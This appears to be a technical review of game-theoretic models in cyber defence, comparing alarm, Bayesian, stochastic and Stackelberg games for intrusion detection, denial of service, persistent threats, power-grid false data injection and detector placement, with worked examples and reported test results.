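# Game theory in cyber defence: intrusion, denial of service, persistent threats and false data injection compared

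## The four attacks and the games used to model them

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It took shape in economics in the mid-twentieth century, and for roughly two decades researchers have applied it to computer security, where an attacker and a defender each plan around the other. An attacker who learns a fixed inspection schedule works around it, so a good defence has to allow for the attacker's reply. Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, start their survey of 80 papers from the trade-off between protection and the resources it uses: even intrusion detection software takes up system resources and the time of the experts who examine its alarms, so a defender with a limited budget must decide how much protection is worthwhile.

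Intrusion, distributed denial of service, advanced persistent threats and false data injection differ in what the defender can see and how long the defender has to respond. Both differences affect the choice of game.

### The attacks

In an intrusion, an attacker gets into a computer or network without permission, often through a software flaw or by tricking an employee over the telephone, and then moves on to other machines. The defender sees this mainly through an intrusion detection system, software that watches hosts or network traffic and raises alarms about suspicious activity. It raises some false alarms and misses some intrusions. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that organisations found the first evidence themselves in only 52% of the 2025 cases investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The defender also has little time to act. The security company CrowdStrike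 (2026) measured an average of 29 minutes between a criminal group's first access and its move to another system, and the fastest group took 27 seconds.

A distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack overwhelms a service with traffic from many machines. In a simple flood, the attacker sends packets to ports on the target, which uses up its network and computing capacity checking and answering them. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small queries to public servers with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. The surge is easy to notice, but it is hard to tell hostile requests from ordinary customers' requests quickly enough. Cloudflare (2026), whose network filters traffic for a large share of the web, recorded 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2026, and 96% of them ended in under 10 minutes.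 Most were over before a human analyst could have seen the alert, so the response has to be automatic. A few attacks last much longer, and one ran for 49.7 hours.

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a well-resourced attacker who enters a network in stages and stays hidden. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, adds that an APT pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period and adapts to the defender's resistance. The attacker gains a foothold on one computer, spreads through the network while acquiring more privileges, and finally steals data or does damage. An APT therefore begins as an intrusion, but the defender may then see nothing for months. Kutscher reports that espionage groups went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, against 14 days across all cases. Intruders who used one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, stayed for nearly 400 days on network equipment that ordinary monitoring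 software does not cover. By then, organisations that keep logs for 90 days had lost the record of how the attacker got in. The defender needs a long-run policy that includes how often to check or reset machines that nobody has reason to suspect.

False data injection means altering sensor readings so that a control system acts on false information about its own state. The standard example is the electric power grid, where a control centre estimates the network's state, such as the voltage angle at each connection point, from meter readings. In a common linear approximation, the readings $z$ depend on the state $x$ through $z = Hx + e$, where the matrix $H$ describes the grid's layout and electrical properties and $e$ is measurement error. The control centre computes the best-fitting estimate $\hat{x}$ and then checks the residual $\lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert$, the gap between the actual readings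 and those the estimate implies, treating a residual above a set threshold as a sign of bad data.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can get past this check. An attacker who knows $H$ picks any error $c$ and adds $Hc$ to the readings. The estimate shifts by exactly $c$, and the residual does not move:

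$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

The operator sees readings that are consistent with each other but describe a false state of the grid. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker could in most cases plant a chosen false value in one state variable by controlling 10 meters. The attacker needs access to those meters, many of which are on protected sites, and needs to know the grid's current layout, which changes often. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, have since weakened the second requirement by constructing false readings for the full nonlinear model from past measurements and the general form of the power-flow equations, without the particular grid's model. They note that residual tests remain the main check in practice. The state estimate informs decisions about generation, possible equipment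 failures and protective equipment, so the defender has time to act only until one of those decisions relies on the false value.

### Detection, mitigation and moving targets

Detection is finding out that an attack is happening. When a residual test flags a batch of inconsistent readings, the control centre has detected a problem, but the grid is no safer until someone removes the bad data. Mitigation is reducing an attack's damage by blocking, moving, resetting or repairing. For example, reinstalling a server's operating system removes an intruder whether or not anyone knew the intruder was there. A method that is good at detection may therefore contribute nothing to mitigation, and vice versa.

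Moving target defence mitigates attacks by repeatedly changing a system's configuration so that what the attacker has learned goes out of date. A company might move a service between network addresses, and a grid operator might alter the electrical properties of power lines, which changes $H$ and spoils an attack built on the old one. Every change costs money or disrupts service, so the defender has to choose how often to change the configuration and what to change it to.

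### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player, counting damage, costs and gains. Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues (2013) write it as benefit minus cost in *Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy*. Collins and colleagues reproduce a small example from early work on intrusion detection. In each cell below, the defender's payoff comes first.

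| | Attacker attacks | Attacker waits |
|---|---|---|
| Defender raises the alarm | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Defender stays silent | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |

The defender loses 1 for a false alarm and 5 for a missed attack. The attacker gains 5 from a missed attack and loses 1 if the defender raises the alarm during an attack. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender always raises the alarm, the attacker does better to wait. But if the attacker waits, the defender does better to stay silent, and then the attacker does better to attack.

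The solution is a mixed strategy, in which each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the defender raises the alarm with probability $p$. The attacker's average payoff from attacking is then $-p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 6p$, which equals the payoff from waiting when $p = 5/6$. Suppose the attacker attacks with probability $q$. The defender loses $5q$ on average by staying silent and always loses 1 by raising the alarm, so the defender is indifferent when $q = 1/5$. At these probabilities, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The defender's average payoff is −1 and the attacker's is 0.

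That is a Nash equilibrium: a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Write $x$ for the defender's mixed strategy, $y$ for the attacker's, and $U_D$ and $U_A$ for their average payoffs. The pair $(x^*, y^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$U_D(x^*, y^*) \ge U_D(x, y^*) \ \text{for every } x, \qquad U_A(x^*, y^*) \ge U_A(x^*, y) \ \text{for every } y.$$

In 1950 John Nash announced a proof that a Nash equilibrium exists in any game with finitely many players, each of whom has finitely many actions and may randomise over them. Holt and Roth (2004) offer an intuitive test in *The Nash equilibrium*: if all the players announced their strategies at once, nobody would want to reconsider.

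A Nash equilibrium treats the two sides as choosing simultaneously. Often an attacker can watch first, for instance by probing a network for weeks to learn how its defences usually behave. A Stackelberg game captures this: the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker responds after observing it. The attacker sees the probabilities, though not the result of the next random draw. If $BR(x)$ is the set of the attacker's best responses to $x$, the defender solves

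$$\max_{x} \ \max_{y \in BR(x)} U_D(x, y), \qquad BR(x) = \arg\max_{y} U_A(x, y).$$

The inner maximum means that an attacker with several equally good responses picks the one that is best for the defender. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) uses this version, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, whereas Collins and colleagues use a minimum instead, which breaks ties against the defender. The choice usually makes little difference. In the alarm game the defender commits to $p = 5/6$, the attacker is indifferent and waits, and the defender's average loss falls from 1 to 5/6. If ties went the other way, the defender could raise $p$ slightly, making waiting strictly better for the attacker while adding almost nothing to the average loss.

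Under the favourable tie rule, committing first never gives the defender less than a Nash equilibrium would. In the alarm game the defender's probabilities are the same either way, but in other games commitment can change them. In a two-by-two example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the leader earns 1 at the only Nash equilibrium and 2.5 by committing to play each of its two actions half the time, although one of them would never make sense in simultaneous play. The Stackelberg model also assumes less about the attacker, who needs to learn only the defender's probabilities. The simultaneous game assumes that the attacker can work out the defender's strategy from the defender's payoffs, which Korzhyk and colleagues find much harder to justify. They suggest this may be why the systems that scheduled police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and air marshals on US flights used Stackelberg games.

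### Matching the game to the attack

A zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, suits attacks that come close to pure conflict, such as a flood of traffic from an attacker who wants only to knock out a service. Manshaei and colleagues describe the same reasoning in wireless jamming, where researchers often measure payoffs in lost data throughput. Zero-sum games are mathematically convenient because, with two players and finitely many actions, the Nash and Stackelberg solutions give the same answer.

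When one player's loss is not the other's gain, the model must be a general-sum game, in which the players' payoffs need not cancel out. In the game above, a false alarm lowers the defender's payoff by 1 without raising the attacker's. Similarly, an attacker may spend money on tools without benefiting the defender.

A web server facing a possible DDoS attack has another difficulty, since the sender of a request may be a customer or a hijacked machine. A Bayesian game is one in which a player is unsure of the other's type and holds probabilities over the possible types. With probability $P(\theta)$ on each type $\theta$, and $y_\theta$ for what that type does, the defender chooses $x$ to maximise

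$$\sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\, U_D(x, y_\theta, \theta),$$

and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. The effect on the alarm game is large. Suppose that only a fraction $\pi$ of users are attackers and that the rest are harmless. Even if every attacker attacks, silence costs the defender $5\pi$ on average and an alarm costs 1. Unless more than one user in five is hostile, a defender with these payoffs should never raise the alarm without further evidence.

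An APT moves through a network step by step, and each step changes what both sides can do next. This calls for a stochastic game, played over time, in which the players' actions change the state of the system, partly by chance. The state $s$ might list which computers the attacker controls. A rule $P(s' \mid s, a_D, a_A)$ gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after the defender's action $a_D$ and the attacker's action $a_A$, and each player typically maximises an expected sum of payoffs with less weight on later ones,

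$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, u_i(s_t, a_{D,t}, a_{A,t})\right], \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

A strategy in a stochastic game has to specify what to do in every state, which makes these games much larger. Hidden attackers also pose a problem, because a defender who cannot tell which computers are compromised does not know the state. A game can be both stochastic and Bayesian.

### Equilibrium as prediction and as advice

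Researchers use equilibria for two purposes with very different requirements. One is to predict behaviour. Holt and Roth explain that an equilibrium, used this way, is a point where a process of adjustment can stop, after people have tried things, compared results and changed course until no change helps. They don't need to compute the equilibrium or know the other players' payoffs. Zhu and Rass (2018) are partly referring to prediction when they write in *Game Theory Meets Network Security* that the equilibrium gives a quantitative forecast of security outcomes.

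A working defender usually wants a strategy that can be computed in advance and then deployed on a real system. Collins and colleagues call this the prescriptive use of game theory and point out that it requires the defender to know who the players are, what each can do and what each outcome is worth to them. Errors in that knowledge can increase the defender's losses. Suppose the defender in the alarm game commits to $p = 5/6$, but a successful attack is really worth 10 to the attacker instead of 5, an error the defender cannot detect from the calculation. Attacking then earns 5/6 on average, so the attacker always attacks, and the defender loses 5/3, twice the loss the defender had calculated.

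A zero-sum model eases the problem somewhat because the defender's losses determine the attacker's payoffs. The defender's equilibrium strategy then caps the average loss whatever the attacker does, rationally or not. But that guarantee holds only if the model includes every action the attacker can take and gets the losses right, and it doesn't cover costs that a zero-sum game leaves out.

Five questions therefore apply to each of the eight cases that follow. Does the method detect an attack or mitigate it? What must the defender know beforehand about the attacker and the system? How large a network or grid have researchers solved the game for? How do they find the solution, and is it exact or approximate? Does the evidence for the method come from a proof, a simulation, recorded data or a live system?

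## Intrusion: deciding when to raise an alarm

An intrusion detection system has to be sensitive enough to catch attacks that aren't obvious without overwhelming its operators with false alarms. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Decision and Analysis in Network Intrusion Detection* (Alpcan and Başar, 2003) was an early attempt to treat this tuning problem as a contest. The paper proposes a simple warning display for administrators and a general-sum game between an attacker and the detection system, which it illustrates with two worked examples. The alarm game introduced above comes from this paper and models only detection.

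### What the solution depends on

In the version that Collins and colleagues give, the only equilibrium is the mixed one already worked out. Symbols make it easier to try other numbers. Let $f$ be the cost of an alarm (1 in their version), $m$ the loss from a missed attack (5), $g$ the attacker's gain from success (5) and $c$ the attacker's penalty when the alarm sounds (1). The defender raises the alarm with probability $p$ and the attacker attacks with probability $q$. Each must leave the other indifferent:

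$$g(1-p) - cp = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; p^* = \frac{g}{g+c} = \frac{5}{6}, \qquad mq = f \;\Rightarrow\; q^* = \frac{f}{m} = \frac{1}{5}.$$

The defender's average payoff is $-f = -1$. The defender's alarm rate depends only on the attacker's payoffs, so if the cost of an alarm doubles to 2, the defender still raises one five times in six. But attacks become twice as frequent, because the attack rate depends only on the defender's payoffs, and the defender's average payoff falls to −2.

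Committing to 5/6 in advance improves the defender's payoff to −5/6 if an indifferent attacker waits. But if success is really worth 10 to the attacker, the attacker always attacks and the defender's payoff drops to about −1.67. Overestimating $g$ hurts the defender much less, as shown by the payoffs below, which assume that an indifferent attacker waits.

| Alarm rate | Success worth 5 to the attacker | Success worth 10 |
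|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | −0.83 | −1.67 |
| 10/11 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| Always | −1 | −1 |

A defender unsure of the attacker's gain should therefore err towards too many alarms. With these payoffs, there is little reason to randomise at all. Always raising the alarm guarantees −1. The best possible commitment improves on that by only 1/6, and it risks a loss four times as large as the improvement if the estimate of $g$ is wrong.

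That conclusion comes partly from the made-up numbers, in which the penalty for a false alarm is a fifth of that for a missed attack. It also comes from the game's strange assumption that the defender decides whether to raise the alarm without looking at any evidence.

### Adding an imperfect sensor

Alpcan and Başar (2004), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Intrusion Detection in Access Control Systems*, added sensors that sometimes miss attacks and sometimes report attacks that did not happen. In slides presenting the paper, Hammar (2021) works through the smallest case, which has one sensor and one vulnerable system. The sensor sends an alert in 2/3 of cases with an attack and 1/3 of cases without one. The defender sees whether there is an alert and chooses whether to respond.

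The defender gains 5 by responding to a real attack and loses 15 by ignoring one. It loses 10 by responding to a false alert and 5 by responding when there was no attack and no alert. The attacker loses 5 if the defender responds to the attack, gains 10 if the defender ignores it, and gains 5 if the defender responds to a false alert. Hammar finds the equilibrium with the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard exact method for two-player games. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks with probability 1/5, and the defender responds to 86% of alerts and never responds without one.

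Bayes' rule explains the 86%. When attacks occur one time in five, only a third of the alerts are genuine:

$$\frac{\tfrac15 \cdot \tfrac23}{\tfrac15 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac45 \cdot \tfrac13} = \frac13.$$

At that probability, responding and ignoring both give the defender an expected loss of 5, so the defender is willing to choose between them at random. Without an alert, the chance of an attack is only 1/9, so not responding is clearly better.

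A better sensor changes both players' behaviour. Suppose it caught 90% of attacks and gave a false alert on 10% of quiet occasions, with the payoffs unchanged. By the same calculation, the attacker would attack on only one occasion in 19, and the defender would respond to 5/7 of alerts. The defender's average loss would fall from 3 to about 0.79, even though it would respond to a smaller share of alerts than before, because the attacker would have more to fear from each attempt.

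Hammar lists several weaknesses of this model. The game tree becomes hard to analyse for a large system, its many parameters are hard to set, the equilibrium depends heavily on payoffs that may not be realistic, and it is unclear whether a mixed strategy makes sense in practice. Alpcan and Başar's second version avoids the tree by letting the players choose intensities: how hard to attack, $a_A$, and how strongly to respond, $a_D$. With one type of attack and one response, the best replies are

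$$a_D = \frac{c_D + \gamma d\, a_A}{2\alpha}, \qquad a_A = \frac{v c_A - \gamma d\, a_D}{2\beta},$$

with any negative value replaced by zero. Here $c_D$ and $c_A$ are the defender's damage and the attacker's gain, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the cost of acting, $d$ is the sensor's detection rate, $v$ is the system's vulnerability and $\gamma$ is the weight on detection. A heavier attack calls for a stronger response, but a stronger response makes the attacker ease off, so the two lines cross only once. The paper proves that the equilibrium is unique for any number of attacks and responses and gives a formula for it when $\gamma$ is small enough. It needs fewer parameters than the tree, though Hammar asks whether cyberattacks really come in continuous amounts.

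### When the user may be harmless

So far the defender has known that there is an attacker, though not always whether the attacker would strike. A defender monitoring a logged-in user usually does not know whether that user is an attacker, so the game has to be Bayesian, with a malicious and a harmless type of user.

Let $\pi$ be the probability that the user in the alarm game is malicious. Below $\pi = 1/5$, a defender with no other evidence stays silent, so every malicious user can attack safely. Above 1/5, the defender again raises the alarm with probability 5/6, and a malicious user attacks with probability $1/(5\pi)$. If 30% of users are malicious, for example, each attacks two times in three. As the share of malicious users rises above 1/5, each attacks less often, so the overall attack rate stays at 1/5.

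Alerts change the defender's estimate of $\pi$. Suppose one user in 1,000 is malicious and attacking, and the sensor sends an alert for 90% of such users and 1% of harmless ones. After one alert, the probability that the user is malicious is only about 8%, below the 20% that justifies an alarm. A second, independent alert raises it to 89%. Raising the sensor's detection rate to 100% would increase the probability after one alert only from 8% to 9%, whereas cutting false alerts to one harmless user in 1,000 would increase it to 47%. When attackers are rare, false alerts therefore affect whether an alert is worth acting on more than missed attacks do.

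A malicious user can anticipate this and act harmlessly for a while to keep suspicion low. Repeated Bayesian games therefore use a stricter solution, the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which both players choose their best action at every stage and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The defender also needs to know less in Bayesian games. The defender must know the attacker's payoffs in 11 of the 15 intrusion-detection papers that Collins and colleagues tabulate, but not in the three Bayesian ones. The defender still needs a believable list of types and a probability for each.

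Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2012), in *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game*, solved a case in which the intruder is known to be hostile but may be a spy or a spammer. The spammer mostly attacks the mail server, in a known random pattern, and only the spy plans ahead. The defender counts attacks on the file server during a fixed period and labels the intruder a spy if the count reaches a threshold. The defender must set the threshold low enough to catch spies without mislabelling too many spammers.

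At equilibrium the spy's attack counts follow a truncated version of the spammer's distribution. The reason lies in the defender's choice between neighbouring thresholds. Let $s_h$ and $b_h$ be the probabilities that a spy and a spammer make exactly $h$ attacks on the file server, and let $\pi$ now be the probability of a spy. Raising the threshold from $h$ to $h+1$ misses the spies who attack exactly $h$ times and spares the spammers who do so. With costs $C_M$ for a missed spy and $C_F$ for a false alarm, the defender is indifferent when

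$$\pi\, C_M\, s_h = (1-\pi)\, C_F\, b_h.$$

$s_h$ has to be proportional to $b_h$, so that the spy blends in with the spammers. The defender picks a threshold at random from a set that includes very large ones, with each equally likely. If each further attack is worth the same to the spy, each must also add the same risk of detection, and equally likely thresholds achieve that.

Dritsoula and colleagues show how to compute these equilibria in polynomial time, so the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Other threshold games are similarly tractable. In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021), the defender faces an attacker of unknown type and periodically draws a new detector threshold at random. The paper solves this game by linear programming, a fast standard method for optimising under linear constraints,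 and gives the exact condition under which an equilibrium with random thresholds exists. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) shows that its general-sum game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game and derives formulas for them.

### Learning instead of assuming

A defender who meets the same attacker many times could estimate the attacker's behaviour instead of guessing the attacker's payoffs. Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar (2010) studied this in *Security Games with Decision and Observation Errors* using fictitious play, in which each player records how often the opponent has chosen each action. Every round, each player updates the record, works out the best reply to those frequencies without needing the opponent's payoffs, and draws an action from that reply. The reply always includes some randomness because the model gives players a small bonus for being unpredictable.

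A player who knows the error rates of its observations can correct the record for them. Suppose a sensor alerts on 90% of attacks and 10% of quiet rounds, and the defender has seen alerts in 26% of rounds. The true attack rate $q$ satisfies $0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.26$, so it is 20%. Nguyen and colleagues prove that players who know the correct error rates can still reach the equilibrium of the error-free game. They also show that when players sometimes carry out the wrong action by accident, the equilibrium frequencies of actual actions stay the same if the players know how often they make such mistakes. If they don't know, the frequencies settle at different values.

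The convergence proofs cover games in which each side has two actions, so they apply to the alarm game but not to a game with a realistic list of attacks and responses. The defender also needs many rounds against an opponent who keeps learning by the same rule, and an intruder who needs to succeed only once may not play that many.

### Evidence from surveys and recorded traffic

Kiennert, Ismail and colleagues (2019) reviewed this literature in *A survey on game-theoretic approaches for intrusion detection and response optimization*, along with work on Markov decision processes, which model one decision-maker in a changing, partly random environment. They start from the premise that a detection system's efficiency depends mainly on its configuration and precision, and they sort the papers by what each tries to optimise, such as where to put detectors. They conclude that the models give valuable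 insights for decision-making but share limitations, particularly in their assumptions and in how researchers validate them. Collins and colleagues do not count Bayesian games among the models the 2019 survey covers. They also object that papers on tuning detection systems solve the game for one fixed set of parameters and provide no procedure for recalculating them over time, which a deployed system would need.

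Recorded traffic can test part of this. A common choice is CICIDS2017, a public dataset of labelled network connections captured over five days. *Adaptive Deception Framework with Behavioral Analysis for Enhanced Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) uses it to tune a detector that gives each connection a probability of being an attack. The tuning procedure tries alarm thresholds from 0.25 upwards and keeps the one with the best F1 score, a common measure of accuracy that treats false alarms and missed attacks as equally bad. The best threshold was 0.40, with a score of 0.997. A defender with the alarm game's payoffs would raise the alarm at any probability above 0.20, which is below the range tested. Attacks also made up almost 20% of the test sample, far more than in most live networks, so the high score is a poor guide to how many false alarms an operator would face.

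*When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) applies a different part of game theory to 100,000 connections from the same dataset. It combines several detection models using the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, an auction rule that charges each participant for its effect on the others. Overall accuracy was 99.5%, the same as for the best single model. But on the rare types of attack, each under 5% of the traffic, the combination caught an average of 56%, against 75% for the best single model and 59% for simple majority voting. Most of the traffic was harmless, so the missed attacks, which do a defender the most damage, barely lowered the overall accuracy.

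Both tests replay recorded attacks from 2017, so the attacker cannot respond to a new threshold. They measure sensor quality, which the games take as an input, but do not show whether randomising the alarm would deter anyone. Sensor quality also matters for more elaborate defences. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) reports that game-based strategies on a testbed restored compromised systems faster than fixed schedules did, but that their performance depended on the accuracy of the underlying intrusion detection model.

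## Intrusion: placing detectors across a network

An alarm threshold is useful only if the detector is in the right place. A defender with fewer detectors than links to monitor must choose where to place the detectors. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models this choice as a general-sum game. The method covers detection but not mitigation.

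### The network and the payoffs

The network is a map of a site. Its points are entrances, junctions and targets, and its links are corridors or other connections an intruder can move along. Lin and colleagues consider wireless equipment that both carries data and senses movement, so the intruder may be a person. The same mathematics would also apply to a hacker moving between computers.

The defender can install at most one detector on each link, choosing its type and whether it processes its readings itself or sends them to a nearby server. A complete set of these choices is a configuration, $z$, which must stay within limits on total cost, server load and the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the network. The strongest detector in the tests has a false-alarm probability of 0.55%, but ten of them have a 5.4% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

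The attacker decides which targets to attack and picks one route to each, or stays away. If $p_e(z)$ is the probability of detection on link $e$, the attacker gets along route $r$ unseen with probability

$$q_r(z) = \prod_{e \in r} \bigl(1 - p_e(z)\bigr).$$

Two detectors that each catch 76% of intruders therefore let 5.8% through. For an attack on target $t$ along route $r$, the payoffs are

$$U_D = q_r(z)\,U_D^{u}(t) + \bigl(1-q_r(z)\bigr)U_D^{d}(t), \qquad U_A = q_r(z)\,U_A^{u}(t) + \bigl(1-q_r(z)\bigr)U_A^{d}(t),$$

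where $u$ stands for undetected and $d$ for detected. An undetected attack hurts the defender and benefits the attacker, and a detected one does the reverse. Payoffs add up across targets, and a target the attacker leaves alone gives both players zero.

The defender needs to know in advance every possible entry point, the accuracy of every detector and both players' payoffs at every target. Costs and false alarms appear in the model only as limits, so the defender gains nothing by staying well under budget.

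### Why a predictable placement fails

Lin and colleagues solve the same game under three assumptions about what the attacker sees. In simultaneous play, the attacker sees nothing. In the pure Stackelberg game, the attacker sees the actual configuration. In the mixed Stackelberg game, the attacker sees the probability of each configuration but not which one is drawn.

Suppose three separate routes lead to one target, and the defender has one perfect detector to place. An undetected attack gives the attacker 3 and the defender −1, while a detected one gives the attacker −1 and the defender 1. An attacker who sees a fixed detector takes another route and always gets through. If the defender picks the detector's route at random with equal probabilities, the attacker gets through two times in three, and the defender's average payoff is $-\tfrac23 + \tfrac13 = -\tfrac13$.

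| Placement | Intruder gets through | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, fixed and observed | 100% | −1 | 3 |
| Two detectors, fixed and observed | 100% | −1 | 3 |
| One detector, random | 67% | −0.33 | 1.67 |
| Two detectors, random | 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

One randomly placed detector does better than two fixed ones, but the defender has to choose each route with equal probability. If the defender watches one route half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, the attacker will use one of the less-watched routes and get through 75% of the time. Each day's placement also has to stay secret, because an attacker who learns it before setting off faces the same situation as in the first row of the table.

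This example has no pure Nash equilibrium. Wherever the defender puts the single detector, the attacker prefers an open route, and the defender then wants to move the detector there. In the mixed equilibrium, each player picks each of the three routes with probability 1/3. Lin and colleagues use an even smaller game, with two routes to two different targets, to prove that a pure equilibrium may not exist.

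In *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, Dahan, Sela and Amin (2017) reverse the problem and look for the fewest randomly positioned detectors that reach a target detection rate. In the three-route example, a 50% target requires two detectors.

In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, Kouam and Rass (2026) allow only fixed detector placements, arguing that network administrators need clear instructions and often find random placements difficult to carry out. They compare attackers who see the placement, hold probabilistic beliefs about it or know nothing about it. On attack graphs of one computer network and two robotic systems, their optimised placements beat rules of thumb. They also measure how much the defender gains by disrupting the attacker's reconnaissance. In the three-route example, a hidden fixed detector catches a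 third of the attackers who choose blindly, as many as a random one does, but it loses its value as soon as somebody discovers where it is.

### When committing first helps

Committing to a fixed configuration can be worse for the defender than simultaneous play. In the example, the defender gets −1 instead of −1/3. Committing to probabilities is never worse under the favourable tie rule, but it does not help when the defender's payoffs are the same negative multiple of the attacker's at every target, because the game is then zero-sum apart from the units.

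Commitment can help when payoffs are less directly opposed. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that a committed defender can steer the attacker by choosing something that is not a best response. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the attacker can strike two of three targets and the defender can protect one. The defender loses 11 from an attack on the first target, or 10 if it is protected, and loses 3 from an attack on either of the others, or nothing if it is protected. In simultaneous play, the attacker always strikes the first target, and the defender leaves it unprotected because protection would reduce the loss by only 1. The average loss is 12.5. If the defender commits to protecting the first target two-thirds of the time, it becomes no more attractive than the other two, the attacker strikes those instead, and the average loss falls to 5.

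In randomly generated games, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the best committed strategy was nearly always an equilibrium strategy as well when the attacker struck one target, but often was not when the attacker struck two or three. In Lin and colleagues' model, the attacker may strike every target.

Some of the gain in their model looks less useful. In one example, a perfect detector can cover the only route to a target. A detected attack gives the defender 3 and the attacker −1, while an undetected one gives the defender −1 and the attacker 1. In simultaneous play, the attacker stays away and both get zero. A committed defender does better by switching the detector on slightly less than half the time, which tempts the attacker in and earns the defender almost 1 on average. This works only because the defender values catching an intruder above not being attacked, which the operator of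 a power station probably would not.

### RADAR and RGR

If each link in a 20-link network can have one of three kinds of detector or none, there are about 1.1 trillion configurations before any limits apply. Lin and colleagues prove that finding the best fixed configuration is NP-hard even if all detectors are perfect and cost the same, so no known method is fast in every case. Part of the difficulty is that the defender cannot judge detectors one at a time, because a detector on one route may be useless until others cover the alternative routes.

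Checking a given configuration is easy. If each link has length $-\log(1-p_e(z))$, the attacker's safest route is simply the shortest one, which a standard algorithm finds quickly. RADAR (Resource-Aware Downgrading with Adaptive Refinement) uses this check repeatedly to search for a good fixed configuration:

1. Put the strongest detector on every link, ignoring the limits.
2. For each link, consider replacing the detector with the next weaker one, or removing it if it is already the weakest. Work out how the attacker would reroute and score the change.
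3. Make the change with the highest score, and repeat until the configuration respects every limit.
4. Try strengthening each link by one step, repairing any broken limits as before, and try swapping the settings of two links. Keep the best result if it raises the defender's payoff, and stop when nothing does.

The score for moving from configuration $z$ to a weaker one $x$ is

$$\frac{\sum_j [g_j(z)-1]_+\,\bigl(g_j(z)-g_j(x)\bigr)}{F(z)-F(x)},$$

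where $g_j$ is the use of resource $j$ as a fraction of its limit, $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative values into zero, and $F$ is the defender's payoff. A change scores well if it relieves the limits that are currently broken at little cost in payoff. Changes that relieve them at no cost come first.

The shortest-route calculation no longer works when the defender randomises. For example, an intruder might go left or right at each of two successive junctions, while the defender tosses a coin to decide whether to guard both left branches or both right branches. An intruder who turns the same way twice gets through half the time, but one who changes direction is always caught. Every branch still has the same 50% chance of a guard, so no set of separate link lengths can distinguish these routes. Finding the attacker's best route is now NP-hard too.

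RGR (RADAR-Guided Restricted Game) therefore works with short lists of actions:

1. Start with a few configurations and a few attacks, and solve that small game exactly.
2. Use RADAR to look for a new configuration that would improve the solution. In simultaneous play, this means a better reply to the attacker's current mixed strategy. In the Stackelberg version, the score also rewards configurations that keep the attacker from switching to another action.
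3. Collect the attacker's best routes against each configuration in the defender's mixture, and add several of the shortest routes using link lengths averaged over the mixture. Calculate the true chance of getting through on each, and keep the best route to each worthwhile target.
4. Add any useful discoveries to the lists and solve again. Stop when there are none, or after a set number of rounds.

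When RGR stops, the defender knows only that this search found no improvement. A better configuration or route may still exist.

### Test results

Lin and colleagues tested both methods in simulation on diamond-shaped networks of 4, 7 and 10 points and on random networks of 6 to 10 points. They could list every possible action only for networks of up to 8 points. For those networks, they ran RADAR on 3,500 cases, made up of 100 examples of each of five kinds of network, each tested under seven sets of resource limits. The gaps below are percentages of the range between the defender's best and worst payoffs.

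| Method | Found the best configuration | Average gap | Largest gap | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking every configuration | 100% | 0% | 0% | 19.0 ms |
| RADAR | 47.3% | 3.6% | 48.4% | 0.33 ms |
| RADAR without step 4 | 23.1% | 8.7% | 75.5% | 0.19 ms |
| Adding the best single upgrade each time | 14.4% | 42.9% | 78.0% | 0.03 ms |

The last row shows that judging detectors one at a time works badly. RADAR does much better on average, but it occasionally misses by almost half the range. On the 8-point networks it took 0.59 milliseconds, 116 times as fast as the 68.6 milliseconds for exhaustive search. But a defender doesn't need RADAR on networks this small, because exhaustive search gives the exact answer in under a tenth of a second. RADAR would be useful on larger networks, where its accuracy is unknown.

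RGR came closer in 1,000 runs on the same kinds of network. The defender's payoff differed from that of the full game by an average of 0.47% (at most 15.7%) in simultaneous play and 0.43% (at most 4.3%) in the mixed Stackelberg game. Some of the difference in simultaneous play may come from the two calculations reaching different equilibria. RGR found the attacker's true best response in 99% of cases with the averaged link lengths from step 3 and in 54% without them.

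On the larger networks, every Stackelberg run finished, as did every simultaneous-play run except 13 of the 100 on 10-point random networks. No exact solutions are available to compare these results with, and Lin and colleagues report no running times for RGR. They also acknowledge that their records omit the baseline resource limits, the choice of entry points and targets, and how they generated the payoffs, so other researchers can't yet repeat the experiments.

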